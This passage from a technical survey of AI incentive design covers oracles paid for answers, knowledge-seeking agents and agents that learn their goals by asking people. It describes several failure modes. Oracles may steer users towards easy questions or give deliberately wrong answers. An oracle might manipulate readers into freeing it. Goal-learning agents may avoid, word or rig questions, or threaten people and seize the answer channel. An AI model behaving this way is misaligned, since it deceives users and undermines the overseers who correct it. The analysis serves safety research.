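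where m is the expected score from answering, β is the strength of the anchor, v₀ is the original value of v, and σ′ is the slope of the curve. The slope multiplies both terms. When the model almost never answers, the slope is close to zero, so the reward for good answers and the pull of the anchor both fade.

If each question had its own v, training would not suppress answers to easy questions, because m is positive for them. But in a real model, many questions share the same internal settings. If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points on average, training the model to stop answering hard questions also suppresses its answers to easy ones.

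In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from essentially 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. This is strong evidence that training can make a model stop answering questions it would get right, but Che and colleagues built the mixture of questions to produce this failure. They suggest that models in successful experiments may have faced easier mixtures. Wei and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, because their Llama model began with more right answers than wrong ones when it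 had documents. A Qwen model without documents began with 48.1% wrong and 30.6% right. After training, it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions and its right answers fell to 24.9%, but it did not stop answering altogether.

The size of the designer's penalty can also stop mattering under a common method of comparing attempts, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, abstains in seven and answers in one. If the answer earned r, its normalized reward is √7 ≈ 2.65 when r is positive and −2.65 when r is negative, whatever the size of r. A penalty of 3 or 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The confidence threshold for answering moves to 0.5, so the model learns to answer questions on which it is only 60% sure.

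Researchers have proposed two kinds of repair. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for answers, lowers the reward for abstaining on questions the model can probably answer and lowers it further to counter collapse. Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question in training and state its confidence. They use a proper scoring rule to reward honest confidence, and the designer applies the threshold only when people use the model. With this method, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

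Used alone, the scoring rule again favours near-certainty, including near-certainty that an answer is wrong. Under the squared-error score with 1 added, a model that accurately reports its chance of being right scores an average of 0.79 on a question it gets right 30% of the time, but 0.91 on one it gets right 10% of the time. It could therefore raise its score by giving worse answers to hard questions and reporting lower confidence. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for correct answers with a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the expected total is 1.39 at 30% and 1.11 at 10%, so the model scores higher when it answers correctly more often.

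### Steering people towards easy questions

A well-set penalty tells the oracle when to answer, but it doesn't make all questions equally rewarding. If the oracle follows the rule, the most it can expect from a question is

max(0, (p − t)/(1 − t))

At t = 0.75, the oracle's expected reward is 0.96 when it is 99% sure of its answer, 0.2 when it is 80% sure, and zero when it is 75% sure or less. An oracle that could choose its questions would therefore choose easy ones, just as the agent chose to ask whether the door was red.

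People normally choose the questions, but an oracle's answers can affect what they ask next. Suppose the oracle scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, and someone plans to ask it ten questions on a subject where it is 80% sure each time. If it answers them all, its expected score is 2. If saying "I don't know" to the first would make the person switch to a subject where the oracle is 99% sure, its expected score is 9 × 0.96 = 8.64. Even if it had to give a deliberately wrong first answer to cause the switch, its expected score would be 5.64. The oracle could also steer people by giving dull answers on hard subjects or by suggesting an easy follow-up question at the end of each reply. A designer who looked only at accuracy might see this steering as an improvement.

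The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes the oracle can predict and influence what people will ask. It also assumes the oracle cares about its total reward over many questions, which is the assumption a designer can most easily try to change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an episodic reward, under which the oracle aims only for the reward from its next answer. They were concerned with a different danger, that answers which are each safe might together help a powerful oracle escape its restrictions, but the episodic reward applies equally to steering. In the example, the nine later questions no longer count, so the oracle compares only 0.2 for answering, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a deliberate error, and it answers.

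The preference for easy questions can be useful even within a single question. To find the most likely value of some quantity, Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle name a value and state its probability, p, under a proper scoring rule whose expected reward rises with p. If the expected reward is p² and the oracle gives the left box a probability of 0.7 and the right box 0.3, its expected reward is 0.49 for naming the left box and 0.09 for naming the right, so it names the left box.

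### The counterfactual oracle

Even with an episodic reward, an oracle can earn more by choosing a forecast that comes true because people act on it before anyone checks it. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance that the system will hide the answer. If it does, an automatic process waits for the true outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle's episode ends with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

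R = I·S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it does not, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle's best answer is what it expects F to be if nobody reads its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy could forecast 10.5 and be exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers, but not on answers people read. The design removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the forecast people read is of what would have happened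 if they hadn't read it.

The design is also hard to run. Each question must be precise enough to check automatically. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment when the answer is hidden, so that the answer can be checked. When an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and base its answer on a world in which they read the second one's reply. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides one answer in a hundred, people must ask about a hundred questions for the oracle to learn from one.

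### Which incentive each design removes

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to compare these designs. Its diagrams show the system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. Roughly, a system may have an incentive to control a fact if a chain of arrows leads from that fact to the reward. It can act on the incentive if a chain also leads from its decision to the fact.

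In a causal diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another runs from the state of the world to the reward. The system therefore has both the incentive and the ability to change the world. The counterfactual oracle never has both. When people read its answer, its reward is always 0, so no arrows lead to the reward and the oracle has no incentive to change the world. When nobody reads the answer, the oracle still has the incentive, but it lacks the ability because no arrow leads from the answer to the world.

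Everitt and colleagues' diagrams cover one question at a time. Steering requires a longer chain, in which the first answer affects the second question and the second question affects the second reward. An episodic reward breaks this chain by leaving the second reward out of the oracle's objective.

| Design | Gains by changing the outcome it forecasts? | Gains by steering later questions? |
|---|---|---|
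| Reward for accuracy over many questions | Yes | Yes |
| Episodic reward for accuracy | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual reward over many questions | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual and episodic reward | No | No |

The third row shows that hiding some answers is not enough. If the oracle optimizes for later rewards, an answer that people read now can lead them to ask easier questions, and the system will eventually hide and score some of the answers to those questions. The counterfactual oracle therefore depends on an episodic reward too.

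In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the two designs, a reader raised a stronger version of this problem, in which an oracle gives the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads it and sets the oracle free. Armstrong replied that the oracle's episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing from what happens afterwards. The reader asked, "Aren't you just assuming that the AI will play nice?" Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward, so they can in theory define the reward as episodic and, if the oracle needs training, train it that way.

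This is a good answer about what the designer rewards, but a definition can't show that training will produce a system that cares only about its present reward. Designers could also reintroduce the incentive by accident. If they compare versions of an oracle by their accuracy on the questions users choose to ask, they will tend to keep a version that steers users towards easy questions, even if every reward in training was episodic.

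Another reader of *Oracle paper* pointed out that even a truly episodic oracle might have an incentive to manipulate. A very capable one might reason that similar oracles think alike, so if it gives a manipulative answer, others probably did so earlier and may be about to free it. Its answer would make release seem more likely without causing it.

### When the oracle abstains more

The agent asking the questions treats "I don't know" as an undefined answer, so a higher penalty for wrong answers changes the agent's incentives as well as the oracle's. In the two-box example, if the oracle's confidence about which box holds the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, it always answers when the penalty is 1 but abstains half the time when the penalty is 3.

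If the agent receives a flat answer reward of 1, its expected reward for asking about the prize falls from 1 to 0.5, while asking about the red door still earns 1. A penalty for undefined answers would widen the gap. If the oracle is 99% sure of the answer about the door, it also prefers that question, since it expects 0.96 from it and only 0.25 from the one about the prize.

The oracle's caution also directly lowers the agent's expected reward. If the oracle always answers, the agent finds the prize 75% of the time, for an expected reward of 7.5. If the oracle abstains below 75% confidence, the agent's expected reward is 8.75 when it gets an answer and 5 when it has to guess, or about 6.9 overall. An oracle that is 60% sure withholds a hint that would have improved the agent's choice. Abstaining would make sense if a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, but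 here the agent has to open a box anyway.

Having the oracle state its confidence, as in Che and colleagues' fix, avoids this loss. The oracle can answer "left, 60%", and the agent can decide whether that is good enough for its purpose.

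## The knowledge-seeking agent, which is paid in information

A designer can also drop the task and reward the agent only for what it learns. Orseau (2011) proposed an idealised agent of this kind, the knowledge-seeking agent, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. No computer could run it exactly, but researchers have tested scaled-down versions in small simulated mazes. Since the ideal agent reasons perfectly from its evidence, any faults in its behaviour come from the reward rule or from the beliefs it starts with.

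Orseau started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner, which considers every computable world it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a "teacher" has to supply the rewards, and that it can settle into poor behaviour. Aslanides (2016) explains the second problem in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with working versions of these agents. At some point AIXI calculates that more exploration would not raise its expected reward, so it keeps to its present behaviour. In some worlds this calculation is wrong, and AIXI never achieves the best possible result.

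This complicates the earlier finding that rewarding only the task is best for an agent that knows how to use answers. AIXI is an ideal reasoner that uses answers perfectly, but it can still ask too few questions, because how much it expects to gain from a question depends on its starting beliefs. Aslanides cites a proof that some starting beliefs will keep AIXI following a fixed routine as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, even though those beliefs rule nothing out.

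### Three ways to pay for learning

The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a set M of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν is a complete description of how the world responds to actions, and the agent gives it a weight w_ν, the probability that ν is true. A question is one kind of action. Whatever the agent observes next, such as the oracle's reply, is a percept, e. If ν(e) is the probability of e under hypothesis ν, given the agent's action and everything it has seen so far, the agent's overall prediction is

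ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

with the sum running over all the hypotheses in M. Once e arrives, Bayes' rule changes each weight to

w_ν · ν(e) / ξ(e)

so hypotheses that predicted e well gain weight. In the full theory M contains every computable world, and w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Simple worlds therefore start with more weight.

The three versions of the agent differ only in the reward u for a percept:

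Square: u(e) = −ξ(e)

Shannon: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

Kullback-Leibler: u(e) = H(w) − H(w | e)

H(w) is the entropy of the weights before the percept, and H(w | e) is their entropy after it. The square and Shannon agents both get more reward from percepts they thought unlikely. The Shannon reward is the surprise reward from the two-box example, calculated from the agent's real beliefs instead of its stated ones. The Kullback-Leibler agent's reward is the fall in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced this version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) to cope with worlds that contain chance. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces the underlying idea to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

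### A button and a tile

Suppose the agent is in a room with a button and a tile. Pressing the button shows the agent a hidden setting, 0 or 1, that never changes. The tile shows a new fair coin toss each time the agent looks at it. The agent has two hypotheses, "the setting is 0" and "the setting is 1", each with a weight of 0.5. Under both, the tile is fair.

| Action | Square | Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
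|---|---|---|---|
| First press of the button | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Any later press | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any look at the tile | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent sees a 1 on the first press. It had given this a probability of 0.5, so the Shannon reward is 1 bit. The weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1, their entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, and the Kullback-Leibler reward is also 1 bit. Later presses give the agent no new information, so both rewards are 0.

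At the tile, heads also has a probability of 0.5, so the Shannon version earns 1 bit each time it looks. It can collect 100 bits in 100 steps, and it loses nothing by never pressing the button. The Kullback-Leibler version earns nothing from the tile. Both hypotheses gave heads the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by 0.5/0.5, which leaves it unchanged.

The average rewards make the difference exact. Write H(ν) for the entropy of the next percept according to hypothesis ν, and D(ν‖ξ) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's overall prediction from that of ν:

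D(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e))

Here the sum runs over the possible percepts. The Shannon version's expected reward is H(ξ), the entropy of the agent's prediction, and it splits into two parts:

H(ξ) = Σ w_ν H(ν) + Σ w_ν D(ν‖ξ)

The first part is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The second is the expected information gain, which Aslanides shows is exactly the Kullback-Leibler version's expected reward. The noise is 0 and the gain is 1 at the first press, and these values are reversed at the tile.

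Many real sources mix information and noise. If the button shows its true setting only 80% of the time, the first press surprises the agent by 1 bit on average, of which 0.28 bits are information and 0.72 are noise. With repeated presses, the Kullback-Leibler agent's expected total reward approaches 1 bit, while the Shannon agent keeps receiving about 0.72 bits per press forever.

The Kullback-Leibler agent can't earn more because its rewards add up to the entropy it started with minus the entropy it has left. They are therefore much like the "potential-based" rewards that Krakovna and colleagues exempted from their warning, with certainty as the score. (Discounting later rewards makes the sum inexact, and the limit assumes that the starting entropy is finite.)

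Unlike the agent in the two-box example, this agent also can't raise its reward by misstating its beliefs. It chooses only its actions, and the weights it gives its hypotheses follow from the starting weights and Bayes' rule. But this describes an ideal agent. If training adjusted a neural network's beliefs to raise this reward, the network could learn to start each episode less certain than it should be.

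### Which coin tosses count as noise

Whether a percept is noise depends on the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent thinks instead that the tile is playing back a recording of 100 tosses, and that every possible recording is equally likely. Each outcome still has a probability of 0.5, but seeing it now rules out half of the remaining recordings, so the Kullback-Leibler version earns 1 bit per look for 100 looks. Similarly, the coin in the earlier payoff table has already landed, so this agent earns 1 bit the first time it asks about the coin, compared with 0.8 bits for asking about the prize.

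The same distinction applies to "undefined" replies. When the oracle fails at random on one question in five, the failures are noise, so this agent gets none of the 0.72 bits they added to the surprise reward. But if the agent doesn't yet know which wordings the oracle's program accepts, it can learn about the program from any untested wording, so it is rewarded for stress-testing. It stops testing once it can predict what the program will do, which could take a very long time for a complicated oracle.

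Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe a related failure in the Shannon version when worlds may stop and return nothing. In their example, the agent has two actions and could be in either of two worlds. The first action returns 0 in one world and 1 in the other, but the world stops 90% of the time. The second action returns 0 in both worlds and stops them half the time. Only the first action can reveal which world the agent is in, but its entropy is about 0.43 bits and the second's is 0.5, so the Shannon agent prefers the second, which teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities of actual percepts to add up to 1 corrects this, giving 1 bit for the first action and 0 for the second.

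An agent might also tamper with what it observes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own inputs, and they compare four kinds of agent that have access to one. The box undermines the purpose of the agents that seek reward, a set goal or correct predictions, while the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended. An agent that writes its own inputs can feed itself high rewards or easily predicted patterns, but it learns nothing from them because it already knows what they will be.

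### What the 2013 theorems guarantee

Orseau's original proof was about how well the agent explores in the long run. As Leike and Hutter state the result, the Shannon version's performance approaches the best possible in every computable world that is deterministic, meaning that nothing happens by chance. In such a world, all of the agent's uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, so surprise and information are the same.

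Orseau and colleagues extended the theory to worlds that involve chance. Their Kullback-Leibler agent works with any countable set of hypotheses and any starting weights. They concentrate on the set of all computable worlds, giving more weight to simple ones. They show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, does not treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

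The result about untaken actions is the strongest of these. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the same starting beliefs learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, but it may stay wrong about actions it never tries. If its actions were questions, it might learn only the answers to those it usually asks, while a knowledge-seeking agent would also learn what other questions would have revealed.

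These guarantees assume that the true world is among the hypotheses. They apply to the agent's predictions, and the agent need not settle on one hypothesis. Aslanides gives the example of a world where emeralds are green but turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, nobody can distinguish that world from the ordinary one.

The agent avoids traps because they cut off information it could still gain. Suppose a corridor has ten unpressed buttons worth 1 bit each, and a door that locks behind the agent leads to a closet with one more button. Entering at once would gain the agent 1 bit and lose it ten, so it presses the ten buttons first. The corridor then has no information left, and the agent has a reason to enter the closet. The agent protects itself only in this sense, and its reward includes no penalty for experiments that harm others.

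The agent can also only avoid traps that it has some reason to expect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a reinforcement learner guaranteed to approach the best possible reward in every computable world will, under a further assumption, end up destroyed or incapacitated. Roughly, an agent that must never miss a better option has to keep trying things, and some of them may be fatal. The result concerns agents that seek reward, so it does not contradict the 2013 theorem, but it means that guaranteeing exploration is a bad idea in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

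### Tests in simulated mazes

Aslanides put the three agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent could see only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. One tile was a dispenser that gave out 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The knowledge-seeking agents could observe the points but earned nothing for them. They planned six steps ahead, simulating 600 futures for each move.

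In one experiment, Aslanides placed a tile next to the starting position that showed random symbols from a large set. The square and Shannon agents stayed to watch it instead of exploring, while the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally. The size of the set matters because with 256 equally likely symbols, each look gives the Shannon agent a reward of 8 bits, far more than it can expect from walking around a maze.

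A second experiment had no such tile, but the dispenser's payouts were still random. Aslanides gave the agents two sets of hypotheses. In one, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was. In the other, it had separate beliefs about each tile. The table shows the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 steps, over 50 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

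| Agent | Unsure only of the dispenser's position | Unsure of every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2% (20.6) | 98.8% (0.9) |
| Square | 66.2% (27.4) | 86.9% (7.8) |
| Shannon | 65.9% (29.6) | 72.7% (10.0) |

When the agents were unsure of every tile, the Kullback-Leibler agent's lead was large and consistent. In the other condition the lead was smaller and the results varied widely. Part of the Shannon agent's shortfall may come from the planning method, which needs to know the highest possible reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), point out that the Shannon reward has no maximum, so they had to pick one arbitrarily. All the runs used the same maze, so they illustrate the theory but are weaker evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

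The first column varies so much because the agents behaved differently after finding the dispenser, which settled everything their hypotheses had left open. The Kullback-Leibler agent had no more information to gain and wandered at random, so its score depended on how early it had found the dispenser. The square and Shannon agents stayed beside the dispenser because its random payouts were the only remaining source of surprise, so they collected significantly more points than a version of AIXI that was trying to collect points. Aslanides had no good explanation for AIXI's poor result, but the square and Shannon agents did well only because the designer had made the valuable tile unpredictable.

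In one run in the 2017 paper, the Kullback-Leibler agent was unsure of every tile. It found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had seen over 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from revisiting tiles, because each visit slightly refined its estimate of how often that tile gave a reward.

### Useful and useless facts

That run would have disappointed a designer who wanted the points. The Kullback-Leibler agent gets no reward from pure noise or from questions whose answers it already knows, but its reward doesn't depend on how useful a fact is. If one button shows which of two boxes holds a prize and another shows which of four colours a pebble is, the agent gets 1 bit of reward for learning where the prize is and 2 bits for learning the pebble's colour. In a world full of pebbles, it might not reach the prize for a long time. The limit on its total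 reward is little help, since a rich world has far more useless facts than the agent could learn in the time the designer can wait.

The maze results suggest a partial remedy, which is to give the agent hypotheses that differ only in what the designer wants to know. When the hypotheses differed only in the dispenser's position, there were 100 possibilities, so the agent could get at most about 6.6 bits of reward, all for learning that position. This has the same effect as rewarding forecasts on a chosen subject, and the same limit, because the designer must know in advance which uncertainties matter.

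An agent can also use expected information to decide when to explore. Lattimore proposed such an agent, BayesExp, in 2013. It normally seeks reward, as AIXI does, but when the information it expects to gain over the coming period exceeds a threshold, it follows the Kullback-Leibler agent's policy for that period and then checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Leike and Hutter report that the proportion of time BayesExp spends exploring also falls towards zero, and that its average reward approaches the best possible, provided it discounts future rewards suitably. AIXI has no such guarantee, so the periods of exploration correct its under-exploration. During those periods, however, BayesExp seeks trivial information as eagerly as information that would help it earn reward, and Cohen and colleagues' warning applies to agents with guarantees of this kind.

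### The cost of computing the reward

To calculate its reward exactly, the ideal agent would have to update its beliefs about every computable world, which no program can do. Leike and Hutter show that if the agent plans over a finite period, a program can keep revising its choices so that they eventually become as close to optimal as the designer likes, but nobody can tell when it has run for long enough. The best method they found for making exactly optimal choices needs a computer with a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever halt, and they expect that no one will find a better method.

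Even the small versions need a lot of computation. For the Kullback-Leibler agent, the planning work grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, because the agent recalculates the entropy of all its weights at every simulated step. With 100 hypotheses, five possible actions and the settings above, it can need up to 180 million basic operations per move, compared with 1.8 million for an agent that receives a reward. If the agent considered every arrangement of walls and empty tiles on a 6 × 6 grid, it would have about 70 billion hypotheses. Aslanides and colleagues avoided such lists by treating each tile separately, which works for a maze but assumes that learning about one tile gives no information about the others.

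## Agents that learn their goals by asking people

In the designs so far, the designer set the reward before the agent asked anything, so an answer could change what the agent believed but not what it was trying to achieve. Some designers can't describe what people want precisely enough to set the reward in advance, so they give the agent several candidate goals and let it work out from people's answers which one to pursue. Some goals are easier to achieve and bring more reward than others, so the agent may earn more if people give one answer rather than another.

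Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how this can go wrong. A capable agent could often predict how its programmer would answer "Should I do action A?" If the answer would leave it with a less rewarding goal, the agent might not ask, or it might word the question to lead the programmer to a different answer. It could also choose whom to ask, or wait until that person was tired. In extreme cases it could threaten the person, or take over the channel that carries the answers and write them itself. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, because the agent's present values partly determine its later ones.

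His example, "Cake or Death", is named after a comedy sketch. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it is equally unsure whether its goal is to produce cakes or deaths. Each cake is worth 1 under the first goal, and each death is worth 1 under the second. The agent can first ask a person which goal is correct. It ought to ask, because it would then score 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2. Without asking, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has a 50% chance of scoring 3 and so averages 1.5.

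Armstrong shows two ways in which the agent could still decide against asking. In one, it mistakenly uses its present, undecided values to judge what it will do after the answer. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking.

The other problem remains even when the agent calculates correctly. Suppose it can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it correctly predicts that the person will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake the cake and earn 1. If it doesn't, its goal stays half cake and half death, and three deaths earn 1.5. Predicting the answer doesn't change its goal until it actually hears it, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes or cause one death instead, it would expect 3 after asking and 1.5 otherwise, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear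 an answer it already knew.

### A bonus for asking permission

One might try to overcome this reluctance by making asking more rewarding than acting. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked through such a case in a comment on Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent is deciding whether to give a person heroin. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and the agent concludes that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1.

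| What the agent does | Value of giving, under the goal it then learns | Value of asking, under the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the drug | **5** | 7 |
| Asks first | −1 | **1** |

Asking is worth 2 more than giving the drug without asking, under either goal. But the agent's action also determines its goal, so it can only get the figures in bold, and it therefore gives the drug without asking. It can never get the 7, because asking leads to the other goal.

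The bonus of 2 works only if the agent's action cannot change the goal. If the values stay at 5 and 7, the agent asks every time, even when it is certain of the reply. It would earn the same 2 points if the reply were random or never came, so it asks for the points rather than to learn, as it would under a flat answer reward. In the heroin case, a bonus above 6 would make the agent ask, but would also give it a stronger reason to ask questions it can already answer in every other case.

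Shah suggested that the agent should choose its action using its current estimate of the goal, and update the estimate only after seeing the result. If it thinks the two goals are equally likely, giving is worth 2 and asking is worth 4, so it asks. Armstrong objected that the estimate itself depends on the agent's earlier actions. The suggestion also works poorly for longer plans, because an agent that judges all its later actions by its current estimate makes the first mistake in Cake or Death and undervalues questions whose answers it would later use.

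### Whether a known answer is worth having

A longer exchange under Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning* was about whether an agent that reasons well about evidence could have this fault. A commenter proposed an AI that asks people whichever questions have the greatest value of information. Armstrong replied that this could be extremely manipulative, because the AI might look for a series of questions likely to end in the conclusion that the person wanted a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure.

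The commenter replied that a question has little value of information if the AI already knows the answer. If the AI thinks it very unlikely that the person wants a lobotomy, it has little reason to ask. If it is unsure, people would want it to ask before acting. If it is confident but wrong, something has already failed, and the commenter saw preventing such false confidence as the proposal's main challenge.

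The commenter also appealed to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis H and the possible answers a,

P(H) = Σ P(a) P(H | a)

so the agent's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the answer. An agent that is 50% sure of "cake", and trusts the person completely, must expect to hear "cake" half the time. If it expected to hear it 90% of the time, it should already be 90% sure. An AI that followed this rule could never expect a series of questions to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, so it would have no reason to design manipulative ones.

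Armstrong did not dispute the rule. He replied that a known answer is "the entire problem" if the designer has programmed the agent to treat asking a person as an endorsement, meaning a sign that a course of action is right, and not as a way to get information. He added that the rule was exactly his definition of an "unriggable" learning process. A designer therefore has to build the learning process to obey the rule.

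Cake or Death supports him on this point. The agent's factual beliefs are sound, since it is certain that the person would say "cake". But it gives the cake goal a weight of 0.5 if it doesn't ask and 1 if it does, and a consistent belief could not vary that way. The weights work as instructions about which goal to pursue after which event, although they look like probabilities. The commenter's argument holds for an agent that treats answers as evidence about a fixed fact, but not for one that treats the answer as making the goal correct.

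Armstrong also doubted that people's preferences are fixed facts. He wrote that when an AI asks about them, both the AI and the person learn something, and the person may form new preferences. He thought an AI would need these new preferences because existing ones are so contradictory and incomplete, but that it could also manipulate someone by influencing which ones they form. The commenter proposed preventing the part of the AI that learns values from predicting how its questions would change the person. That removes deliberate manipulation, but training could still favour manipulative wordings if they happened to lead to higher rewards.

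### Riggable and unriggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the formal definitions. Let h be the complete history of an agent's actions and observations, π its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and ξ its starting beliefs about the world. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) at the end of the history. Before acting, the agent can calculate the average probability that R will end up as its goal:

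Σ P(h | π, ξ) P(R | h, ρ)

where the sum runs over all complete histories. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, at the start and from any later point, and riggable if the agent can change it by choosing a different policy. (Strictly, the condition applies to the average reward function and not to each probability.)

In their example, a child can ask either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and that parent's answer settles the child's goal. The banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The probability of the banker goal is 1 if it asks its mother and 0 if it asks its father, so the process is riggable, and the child in effect chooses its own goal.

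Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever goal is correct.

| Action | Value under the banker goal | Value under the doctor goal | What the child earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both goals, but the child asks its mother because it then earns 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

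A small change in what an agent can do may make its learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a forum's password. If the bot can send only a fixed request for the password, it learns whether each user already knows it. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell every user the password, ask for it, and let them in.

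Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. The agent normally earns reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if its side loses. "White should win" and "black should win" each still have a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

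Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the correct goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's questions only reveal those facts. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the child knows that its parents agree but not what they will say. If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, the process is only unriggable, because the child's choice of which parent to ask still affects the goal when they would disagree.

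The researchers tested these cases with a simple learning algorithm on a 4 × 3 grid. Money worth 10 to a banker lay one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lay one step south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent kept a goal that was half banker and half doctor. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

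| What the agent knows | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Reward by its own goal | Reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither parent's answer | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
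| Only that the parents agree | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to its mother to ask a known question. Going straight for the money would give it only 4.9 under its half-banker goal, so it gains 4.6 by asking, even though the answer carries no information. In the second row, asking the father would bring it only 0.7, so it avoids a question whose answer would show that it was about to do the wrong thing. The researchers ran the algorithm 1,000 times in each case, and the results confirm that ordinary training can lead to these faults. But they built the grid to show the faults, so the results don't show how common they would be in a practical system.

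### Making the agent indifferent, or asking what would have happened

Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes to compensate the agent whenever its goal changes. If it moves from goal u to goal v, its new reward is

v − E(v) + E(u)

plus a constant, where E(v) is what it expects to achieve under the new goal and E(u) what it would have expected under the old one. If the old goal was worth 1.5 and the new one is worth 1, the agent receives an extra 0.5. It therefore has no reason to avoid the change or to seek it.

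But an indifferent agent also has no reason to ask which goal is correct. Armstrong notes that a designer could add a preference for learning, though this would upset the balance. For agents that put probabilities on their goals, he expects such a preference would inevitably make them avoid some answers, for instance when the next person is likely to contradict what earlier people taught them.

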